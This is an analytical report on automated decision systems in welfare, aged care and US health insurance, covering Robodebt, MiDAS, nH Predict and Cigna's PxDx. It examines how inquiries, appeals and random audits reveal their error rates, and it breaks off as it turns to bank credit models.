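Lawyers had the first chance to stop the scheme. In late 2014, before it began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated by spreading annual income evenly across the year might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal to ministers a few months later nevertheless indicated that no change in the law was needed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every such proposal state whether it needs new legislation to be lawful, and that ministers receive any legal advice on the point with it.

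Later warnings also failed to stop the scheme. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal those rulings or change the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not rely on them. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the averaging was unlawful, and the department left the advice in draft. The commission recommended that the agencies bring significant tribunal cases to senior officials' attention, that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions, and that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

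The technical checks were no better. The department hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme in 2017, but PwC never delivered its final report. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called for documentation of every step in such a scheme's data matching, the assumptions behind its forecast savings, and its criteria for excluding particular groups of people. Without such records, even a reviewer with full access would have struggled to compare the system with its design. The commission also called for legal advice on the whole exchange of data between the tax office and the benefits agency.

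Frontline staff had also objected. They would not have needed statistical training to see that a casual worker's income varies from fortnight to fortnight. The commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff while designing new programmes and give them a way to report problems afterwards.

### How two departments misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the Australian government, came closest to being an outside check. After receiving many complaints in 2016 and 2017, the office investigated the scheme twice. Its 2017 report was critical, and its findings gave HuffPost Australia the headline *Centrelink 'Robo-Debt' Program Unclear, Unreasonable And Unfair* (2017). But the investigation did not expose that the scheme was illegal.

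The Royal Commission found that this was partly because the two departments had deceived the Ombudsman. According to the commission's findings, quoted in the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*, officials gave incomplete answers to the Ombudsman's requests and withheld key documents covered by those requests, including the 2014 legal advice. In the commission's view, the departments had thwarted one of the best opportunities to end the scheme, which continued for years afterwards.

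The commission also found fault with the Ombudsman's procedures. The office could have issued formal notices requiring the departments to hand over documents, with penalties for refusing. It sent requests instead because it assumed public servants would answer in good faith. The national Auditor-General had less need to rely on good faith, because the law allowed that office to search agencies' computer systems directly.

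In 2024 the government introduced a bill to give the Ombudsman access to agencies' records, including remotely, and to oblige agency heads and their staff to help its investigations. Civil Liberties Australia told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that the changes were piecemeal, because the Ombudsman would still have no power to settle a complaint and would rely on agencies to change their decisions voluntarily. Matthew Groves, a law professor, replied that the bill was one sensible step among several, including a new appeals tribunal.

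The government gave up averaging in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid. When the same court approved a settlement with recipients in 2021, it put the total debts raised against roughly 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count debts that had no lawful basis. Some of these people may have been overpaid at some point, but the averages could not show who or by how much.

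### Michigan: automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake, but the penalties were much harsher. Under state law, claimants committed fraud only if they intentionally misled the agency. Those who did had to repay the money and could owe a penalty of up to four times the amount. In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud by comparing claimants' statements with employers' records.

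Employers reported earnings quarterly, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over all thirteen weeks. If someone earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, the averaged record would show earnings of $300 a week even in the weeks when the person reported none.

Such a mismatch does not show whether the claimant intended to deceive, so MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped checking. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS could treat the silence as evidence of intent and issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

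Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings later that year. A state review of about 22,000 of these findings found that 93% were wrong. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court cited that figure when it allowed part of another lawsuit by claimants to go ahead. A wider state review found errors in 85% of 40,195 automatic findings and 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff played some part, or about 44,000 wrong findings in total. The difference does not prove that staff involvement reduced errors, because staff may have handled different kinds of case.

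An error rate of 93% among people found to have committed fraud means a precision of 7%. The agency could have noticed this without a sophisticated audit, because experienced investigators checking 20 of those findings at random would on average have found 18 or 19 wrong. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million.

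### The Targeted Compliance Framework: warnings and delays

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework kept cancelling job seekers' payments automatically after April 2022, when Parliament gave officials discretion not to cancel them. Its legal purpose is to encourage people to look for work and to reserve financial penalties for those who persistently fail to do so without a valid reason.

Someone who misses a task without a valid reason can receive a demerit. As demerits accumulate, first a private employment-services provider and then Services Australia assess whether the person can meet the requirements. Those they judge capable enter the Penalty Zone, where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. A third failure cancels the payment, and the person must then wait four weeks and apply again.

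The employment department had reason to distrust the software before it drafted the 2022 amendment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that advocacy groups had warned about automation since the framework began and repeated the warnings to the parliamentary inquiry into the bill. In April 2020 the department's own technical staff found a fault that kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long.

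As a safeguard, the 2022 Act required the head of the department to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. The department drafted one but deferred it after the Robodebt commission reported, so that it would fit with the government's planned law on automated decisions. More than three years after the Act, there was still no framework. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the department should have made one and revised it later if necessary. The department replied that many of the protections already existed in practice.

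Its existing checks mostly covered people's work. Staff reviewed demerits, assessed how providers kept records and trained decision-makers, but the Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone compared the software with the statute. The agreement between the two agencies was also weak, because Services Australia only had to supply "case studies" when asked to show the department that it was applying penalties properly. A separate team investigated cases that had gone badly wrong for individuals, but it was unlikely to see a cancellation that everyone assumed was lawful.

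Outside lawyers raised the error in September 2023, about 17 months after the law changed. The department took nearly six weeks to ask formally for advice and received draft advice in March 2024. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped the cancellations as soon as the lawyers raised the problem, but concluded that by March the department knew enough to act. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. It paused them on 4 July 2024 and told the Ombudsman at the end of November.

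The pause did not cover a neighbouring section of the Act, under which a further 45 people lost their payments automatically. The department did not pause cancellations under that section until September. Together with the 964 earlier cases, this brings the total to 1,009 people. An official who had considered the circumstances of the 964 might still have cancelled some of their payments, so the number who would have kept their money under a lawful process is unknown.

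The consultancy Deloitte completed a separate review of the computer system in June 2025. According to Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review*, Deloitte checked whether the coded rules could be traced back to the law and policies behind them. The department's routine tests had not checked this. Deloitte could give no assurance about the decisions the system produced. It found that the system had become unstable and that the system's logic did not match the legislation.

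Both agencies accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to the press release *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). One is that they not resume the cancellations until policies, processes and software all comply with the law. The Ombudsman planned a second report on whether the process is fair, what part the private providers play and whether the remedy for those affected is adequate.

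### Aged care: an algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

In Australia's aged-care system, people meet an assessor before software makes the decision. The Support at Home programme pays for services that help older people stay in their own homes. According to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Aged Care Act 2024 requires the government to design a system that supports people to do this if they wish.

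An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool then places the person at a funding level using what ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from Australia's national auditor, calls a rules-based algorithm. A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs the services. The assessor cannot change the result. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* still objects to comparisons with Robodebt, because an assessor interviews each person, whereas Robodebt sent out debt notices with no human involvement in individual cases.

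Assessors used to be able to override the algorithm. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence from a Senate hearing that the government decided to remove that power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and it did not use their written observations.

The health department's answer is that funding decisions should be consistent. Money for aged care is limited, and two people with the same needs should not get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. This is a serious argument, and a broad power to override the tool could bring back the differences it was meant to remove. But results can be consistent without being valid. If the algorithm gives too little weight to dementia, for example, it will do so for everyone with dementia.

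Classification errors can have large consequences because the urgency category determines how long a person can expect to wait after assessment, with targets ranging from one month to seven or eight. At the end of March 2026, about 100,000 people were waiting. The Inspector-General of Aged Care argues that the categories do not accurately or consistently reflect people's needs, and that the resulting reassessments cause more delay. Many assessments take place by telephone, which gives the assessor little chance to see how the person manages at home. The Inspector-General also thinks that the tool in practice rations care and limits spending, whatever its stated aim.

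### What the trials of the aged-care tool tested

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

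Aged Care Guide, a sector website, reports that a Senate hearing was told the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. This can be true even if the department's figures are correct. Asking 22,000 people the questions can show whether assessors understand them and how long an interview takes, but not whether the algorithm derives the right funding level from the answers.

The 200,000 assessments are more relevant, but the department used them to adjust the algorithm. A developer who tunes a formula on one set of cases needs different cases to test it on, and an independent measure of the right answer. A large sample does not replace that measure. An analysis in the trade publication Aged Care Insite found no studies of how well the assessments predict the services people later need or what happens to them.

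According to the same analysis, the tool combines eleven separately validated questionnaires, and their errors compound. If each gave the right answer 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all eleven would be right for only 0.95¹¹, or 57%, of people. This estimate is rough, because an error in one questionnaire may not change the final funding level, but it shows why a developer has to validate the combination as well as its parts.

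Complaints brought the problems to light. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the tool had attracted hundreds of complaints by April 2026, five months after its launch. It also noted critics' frustration that the Ombudsman was investigating the complaints but not the algorithm. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible reviews.

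Some people had also asked for a review of their results. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, while 215 people withdrew and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the 224 results they decided. This cannot be taken as the error rate for everyone assessed, because people who think their result is wrong are more likely to ask for a review. Others may have had a wrong result without knowing it, or may have been too ill to challenge it.

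The Ombudsman found that the law gives assessors no way to correct a result they consider clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not see how answers turned into decisions. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". As EconoTimes notes, the Ombudsman did not examine whether the tool's results were clinically right, or work out how many were wrong.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt commission. One called for a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and the release of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The other was for the government to consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The department could have carried out most of the first recommendation itself, but only the government could create such a body.

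On 6 October, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts would be able to reproduce people's results from it. Reproducing the results could reveal coding errors, but it would only verify that the software follows its published rules. To find out whether the rules suit their purpose, the department could ask clinicians to assess a random sample of older people without seeing the algorithm's answer. With 400 people, it could estimate how often the clinicians disagree with the algorithm to within about 5 percentage points. Two clinicians would need to assess at least some of the people, because clinicians also disagree with one another.

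The Ombudsman recommended changing the law to let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. An opposition senator, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill to restore the override. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. An override would help some people whose results are plainly wrong, though experiments on human review suggest that officials often fail to correct a system's mistakes. It would also create a record of where assessors and the algorithm disagree. The department could collect this information now, without changing the law, by asking assessors to write down the result they would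 have given.

### Idaho: a formula examined in court

An American court examined a similar tool more closely. Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare sets a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who receives care at home or in the community under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The budget is supposed to reflect the person's needs. An assessor recorded those needs, and a statistical formula, the "budget tool", used them to calculate the budget.

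In 2011 many people's budgets fell sharply after the department changed how it calculated them. The notices did not explain why, and the department at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. People who had lost money sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that temporarily protected their budgets, because the notices were too vague for anyone to challenge a cut effectively. The case eventually covered about 4,000 people.

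Once the plaintiffs' experts had the formula and its data, they could examine how the department had built the tool. The developers had started with records of past spending, but so many were incomplete or implausible that they discarded about two-thirds. A formula based on the remaining records can work well only if the people in them resemble everyone else in the programme, but records are seldom missing at random. In 2016 the trial judge ruled that the tool produced arbitrary results and violated the participants' right to due process. The state later agreed to develop a new method and to explain its decisions better.

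The judge could rule against the state without knowing how many of the 4,000 budgets were too low, because the state could not show that the formula was reliable and participants had no fair way to contest its results. The department held all of the discarded records and could have examined them before the launch.

### What inquiries can establish

An inquiry with access to internal records can reconstruct the decisions behind a system. A statistician could have shown that many Robodebt debts were wrong by comparing them with people's payslips, but not that government lawyers had questioned the method before the scheme began. The emails about the 2022 amendment show that two agencies had agreed that nothing needed to change. Without those emails, the faulty cancellations would look like a programming error.

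Inquiries are much weaker evidence of how common such failures are, because they usually begin after people complain or sue. Suppose a government runs 200 automated decision systems and inquiries find serious faults in five. Until someone examines a random sample of the other 195, the number of systems with serious faults could be anything from five to 200.

The lack of a comparison group also makes it hard to say which missing check mattered most. Robodebt had poor documentation and unfinished legal advice, but some systems that work well may have them too, and royal commissions don't investigate those. Even if an inquiry shows that heeding a particular warning would have stopped a scheme, it cannot show how often similar warnings elsewhere are mistaken.

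Inquiries also probably miss more of the failures that the people affected don't notice. Someone who receives a debt notice or loses a payment knows that something is wrong, but an older person who gets too low a funding level may never learn that a clinician would have chosen a higher one.

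## Health insurers' coverage tools: what court files and case reviews show

Older people whose insurer stops paying for their care too soon may be as unlikely to discover the mistake as those underfunded by Australia's aged-care tool. In the United States, outsiders know about insurers' coverage software mostly from lawsuits, in which each side describes the software to suit its case. Federal investigators have also checked random samples of insurers' denials.

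### A fixed payment for each member

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. More than 35 million of them have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the benefits. The insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers, and the government pays it a fixed amount per member regardless of how much care the member uses. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audits the programme. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes the central worry that insurers paid this way may deny care to increase their profits.

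Suppose a member needs 30 days in a nursing facility that charges the insurer $400 a day. If the insurer wrongly stops paying after 19 days, it saves $4,400, and the government still pays it the same amount. The denial benefits the insurer but works against the institutional goal of covering the care that members need. The insurer pays for the extra days when a stay is too long, but most of the harm from a stay that is too short falls on the patient.

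An insurer's incentive to deny care has limits, because a patient who goes home too early may end up back in hospital at the insurer's expense. Some denials are also right, since facilities that earn more from longer stays have a reason to keep patients. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, points out in its court filings that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. The conflict of interest is a reason to check an insurer's denials, but it isn't evidence of how many are wrong.

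### What nH Predict predicts

After leaving hospital, people often need nursing or physical therapy, which insurers call post-acute care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care for the insurer's Medicare Advantage members, using a tool called nH Predict. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by patients suing UnitedHealth, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will stay and when the patient should leave.

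UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists other outputs, including how much function the patient may regain, how much help the patient will need at home and the risk of a return to hospital. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They use the prediction to plan the patient's discharge and to help schedule reviews of whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. At each review, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 physicians who serve as medical directors. Only a medical director can deny coverage, and UnitedHealth says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

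Even on this account, an outside reviewer would have reason to test the tool. The time similar patients spent in a facility is a proxy for the time this patient needs. Some of the earlier patients may have left because their insurer stopped paying, so their records would show short stays regardless of how long they needed. A widely used health-risk score had a similar flaw because it used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need for care.

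Comparing predicted stays with actual ones would not validate the tool either. If coverage tends to end near the predicted date, most patients will leave near that date because they can't afford to stay, and the tool will look accurate.

The tool helps to set the dates of reviews, so it could also affect who loses coverage even if physicians make every denial. If each review independently had a 10% chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient who faced two reviews during a stay would have a 19% chance of wrongly losing coverage, and a patient who faced six would have a 47% chance. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule and that federal rules require regular assessments anyway, so a reviewer would need the dates to find out how much the tool's prediction changes them.

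### What the patients allege

The lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, began in November 2023. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. According to the complaint, he started physical therapy after weeks of immobility, and UnitedHealth paid for his nursing facility from 1 to 20 July. It then stopped paying, saying that more days there were not medically necessary, although his therapist had noted weakness and reduced movement. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to keep him there until he died a year later.

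Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, could not walk after leg surgery. When UnitedHealth ended her coverage, she appealed to an independent review organisation, which reversed the denial. By then UnitedHealth had sent her a second denial. The same organisation later agreed that she no longer needed the facility, and she paid about $10,000 herself.

The complaint's most serious allegation, which draws on an investigation by the health news site STAT, is that naviHealth set staff a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that managers disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the projections. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes more sense as an average over many patients. If a coordinator working to that average let one patient stay four days longer than projected, they would have to cut nearly four days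 from other patients' stays.

If naviHealth did enforce the target, an accurate prediction would not have protected patients who recovered more slowly than average. Even a perfect estimate of the average stay would have been too short for them, and the target would have discouraged staff from making exceptions.

The court has so far decided little about these allegations.

| Question | Patients' allegation | UnitedHealth's answer | Court's position |
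|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends coverage? | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Physicians, who do not rely on the tool | Undecided |
| How do staff use the prediction? | They must stay within 1% of it | They plan discharges and schedule reviews with it | Undecided |
| Does the tool affect approval before a stay begins? | Yes, UnitedHealth uses it to deny requests | Physicians never relied on it for denials, and coordinators stopped using it in these reviews in May 2023 | Undecided |
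| Does naviHealth use it for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals? | The complaint treats all post-acute care together | No | Accepted UnitedHealth's sworn evidence when deciding which documents it must produce |

### What the court will and will not examine

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

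That question is separate from whether nH Predict works. UnitedHealth might win if its physicians made every decision, even if they made many of them badly, and it might lose if the tool made the decisions, even if most were medically sound.

The patients could also calculate damages without establishing which denials were wrong. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), one measure is the extra premium that members paid because they expected people, not software, to review their claims.

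UnitedHealth and the patients then disagreed about which documents the company had to hand over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, granted much of the patients' request. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment. It must also produce its savings forecasts for post-acute care, performance and pay records for coordinators and medical directors, and its internal AI Review Board's records. Some of these documents go back to January 2017, more than two years before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth, so the patients can compare the company's practices before and after.

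But the court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because it was not persuaded they were relevant to a contract claim. It also refused, as too broad, a request for documents on whether the company complied with generally accepted standards of medical practice. The patients' experts may therefore learn what managers wanted from the tool and how they paid the staff who used it, but be unable to run the tool on a test case. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's commentary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, notes that the documents UnitedHealth does hand over will not be publicly available.

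The Idaho plaintiffs who challenged their state's budget formula did better, because they obtained both the formula and the data behind it. They claimed the formula was arbitrary, which made its workings relevant. The legal claims that survive in a lawsuit determine what an outside expert can test, and in the insurance case those were contract claims.

By September 2026 no court had found that nH Predict denied anyone care, and the case was still far from trial. In May, the magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence, that the patients cannot challenge premiums filed with a regulator. Under the *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District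 Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), the patients' expert evidence was then due by 14 October, and the two sides were to propose new dates for later steps.

### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure that has spread widely on social media. The figure rests on the claim that patients or their doctors overturn more than 90% of the denials they challenge. The patients make this claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. The complaint also says only about 0.2% of people appeal, but that figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare.

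Even if both figures were right for UnitedHealth, its error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, so they would not show that it is 90%. Suppose the company issues 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 0.2% of them, or 200, and win 90% of those appeals, or 180. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800 denials. The total number of wrong denials would be 180 if all of those were correct and 99,980 if all of them were wrong.

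If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of the appeals, the error rate among denials lies between *ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*). This is the selective labels problem again, except that patients determine which denials are reviewed by choosing whether to appeal.

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that people appealed about 12% of denied requests for prior authorisation (an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it) in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. HHS OIG analysed data from 19 insurers on admissions to nursing facilities in June 2024. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in post-acute and long-term care, the insurers denied 12% of requests, people appealed 18% of those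 denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

| | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint's figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All prior authorisation, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The table's lower limits are more useful than its upper limits, which are close to 100% in every row because most patients never appealed. Insurers reversed about one in six of all their own nursing facility denials in June 2024, a high rate for decisions about people waiting to leave hospital.

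These limits also assume that every successful appeal corrected a mistake. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing document, or because contesting the appeal would cost more than the care. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth usually gives in when a case reaches a federal administrative judge. Appeals can also fail to correct mistakes. Lokken's denial still stood when he died, so anyone counting only successful appeals as mistakes would class it as correct.

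The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the overturn rate shows some people were wrongly denied care and "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". The figures don't support a stronger conclusion because, as with the reviews of aged-care results, the people who appeal may not be typical.

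MedCity News (2026) reports that the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, responded to the 2026 findings by calling the 2024 data outdated, because insurers have since removed more than 15% of their prior authorisation requirements in the programme. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general had ignored wide differences in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. Both points may be true, but removing requirements does not show that the remaining denials are correct, and an insurer worried about a poor facility could offer the patient a better one.

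### How a random review would settle it

An investigator could estimate the error rate by drawing a random sample from all the insurer's denials over a period, whether or not anyone appealed. Physicians who do not work for the insurer would apply Medicare's coverage rules to each patient's record as it stood on the day of the denial. Including some approved cases would keep the physicians from assuming that every file is a denial, and would show how often the insurer pays for care that patients do not need.

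A random sample of 300 denials would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about 6 percentage points. The Minnesota court has already ordered UnitedHealth to name the staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members. Reading the records of 300 randomly chosen patients would take longer than listing staff, but it would show much more about whether the denials were right.

A review like this measures the errors of the whole process, including those made by physicians. To find out how much nH Predict contributes to those errors, UnitedHealth could hide the prediction from a randomly chosen half of its coordinators and compare the denials in the two groups. Only UnitedHealth could run that trial, and the reviewers would still need to be independent of the company.

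### What the inspector general found in a random sample

HHS OIG reviewed Medicare Advantage denials in general, not the work of any one tool. Its investigators drew a stratified random sample of 250 denied prior authorisation requests and 250 denied payment requests from 15 of the largest insurers, all from the first week of June 2019. To stratify the sample, they divided the denials into groups and drew cases from each. Medical coding experts read all the files, and physicians examined the medical records for some of them.

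The HHS OIG reviewers found that 13% of the denied authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for that care. Of the denied payment requests, which were for care patients had already received, 18% met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules.

The files also showed why insurers had wrongly denied care or payment. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more documents when the records they already held were sufficient. Most of the wrongful payment denials in the sample occurred because staff overlooked something or the insurer had not programmed or updated its software correctly. Appeal figures alone could not have distinguished these causes, which require different fixes.

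AHIP called the sample "extraordinarily small", according to Pandya, who co-wrote a legal commentary on the review. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) adds that AHIP stressed that the reviewers had objected to only 33 of 247 authorisation denials and that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018.

The objection about sample size is weak. For a simple random sample of 247, a result of 13% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 9% and 18%. That margin hardly depends on how many denials the insurers issued that week. A better objection is that a random sample of one week in June can't show what happens in the rest of the year. The results are also more than seven years old.

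The 95% approval rate is correct, but it doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. Insurers denied 1.5 million authorisation requests in 2018. If 13% of those denials were wrong, insurers wrongly denied about 195,000 requests, or about 0.7% of all requests. As with the benefits tool's false flags, each side can choose the denominator that supports its case.

The sample also shows that the share of denials overturned on appeal can be a misleading measure of how often denials are wrong. In earlier work covering 2014 to 2016, HHS OIG found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed, compared with error rates of 13% and 18% in the sample. The years and the mix of cases differ, but treating the appeal figure as the error rate for all denials would probably have overstated it several times over.

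But the 13% figure may be too low for nursing facilities today. Appeals alone overturned 17% of nursing facility denials in June 2024. The inspector general's sample covered every kind of care, from scans to injections, so it doesn't measure how often naviHealth was wrong about patients like Lokken.

### Denial rates after UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, compared denials over time. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court relied on the report when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce the older documents.

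The subcommittee's findings are stronger evidence than the complaint because they draw on UnitedHealth's actual denial rates. But in July 2019 UnitedHealth handed much of its post-acute care to a contractor with its own staff, training, targets and software. Any of these could have raised the denial rate, as could the pandemic, which began the next year. A higher rate also does not show that the additional denials were wrong, since UnitedHealth could have been paying for unnecessary stays before. Physicians could check this with the inspector general's method, by reviewing random samples of denials from before and after the change.

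Comparing denials across types of facility could help separate the tool's effect from that of the new staff or targets. In its defence, UnitedHealth says naviHealth manages stays in nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, but uses nH Predict only for nursing facilities. If denials rose much more in nursing facilities than in the two kinds of hospital, that would point towards the tool. An equal rise in all three would make the new staff or targets a likelier cause.

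Insurers can deny a lot of care without nH Predict. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, from the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports the denial rates in the inspector general's two 2026 studies. Insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for rehabilitation hospitals, compared with 12% for nursing facilities. Care in these hospitals costs more, so insurers save more by denying it, and some of the patients could probably recover somewhere cheaper.

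The differences between insurers are harder to explain by patients' needs. Denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%, although all insurers must follow the same Medicare coverage rules. Their members may differ, but probably not enough to explain a fiftyfold gap. Either some insurers pay for many unnecessary stays or others deny many necessary ones, and finding out which would require a review of the files.

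### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna faces a separate lawsuit in California over PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the two are not on a list of accepted pairs. According to the complaint, as Potter describes it, Cigna's doctors could then deny these claims in batches, at about one a second.

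Cigna has publicly replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not artificial intelligence, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. The company also says the check happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. naviHealth, by contrast, uses nH Predict while patients are still in a facility. But a patient whose claim Cigna denies may still have to pay the bill, and may avoid the same test next time.

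A doctor who signs one denial a second cannot be reading the patients' records. The signature therefore adds no check, and the quality of the decisions depends on the list. The speed does little harm if the list is right, but if it omits a diagnosis that justifies a test, Cigna will deny every such claim and the doctors are unlikely to notice.

The list would be fairly easy to test because it is a fixed rule. Specialists could examine the pairs that lead to the most denials, then read a random sample of the patients' records to see whether the codes had left out a good reason for the test. The case has not reached that stage. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the patients until 15 October to ask to sue on behalf of a larger group, and Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request.

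## Bank models: comparing predictions with what happened

Outsiders don't yet know how often Cigna's list of accepted codes is wrong, because nobody has compared its denials with the patients' records. Bank models are easier to check. If a bank estimates that its borrowers have a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, it can count the defaults a year later. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but this doesn't affect estimates for loans it has already made.

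Banking also has some of the oldest formal rules on validation, so validation should be more likely to work there than elsewhere. US regulators issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997 and on validating models generally in 2000. European supervisors inspect many of a bank's models before the bank may rely on them.

### How a default estimate sets a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, so shareholders do not bear the whole cost of a failure. Left to themselves, they would usually choose less capital than is good for everyone else. Regulators therefore set a minimum:

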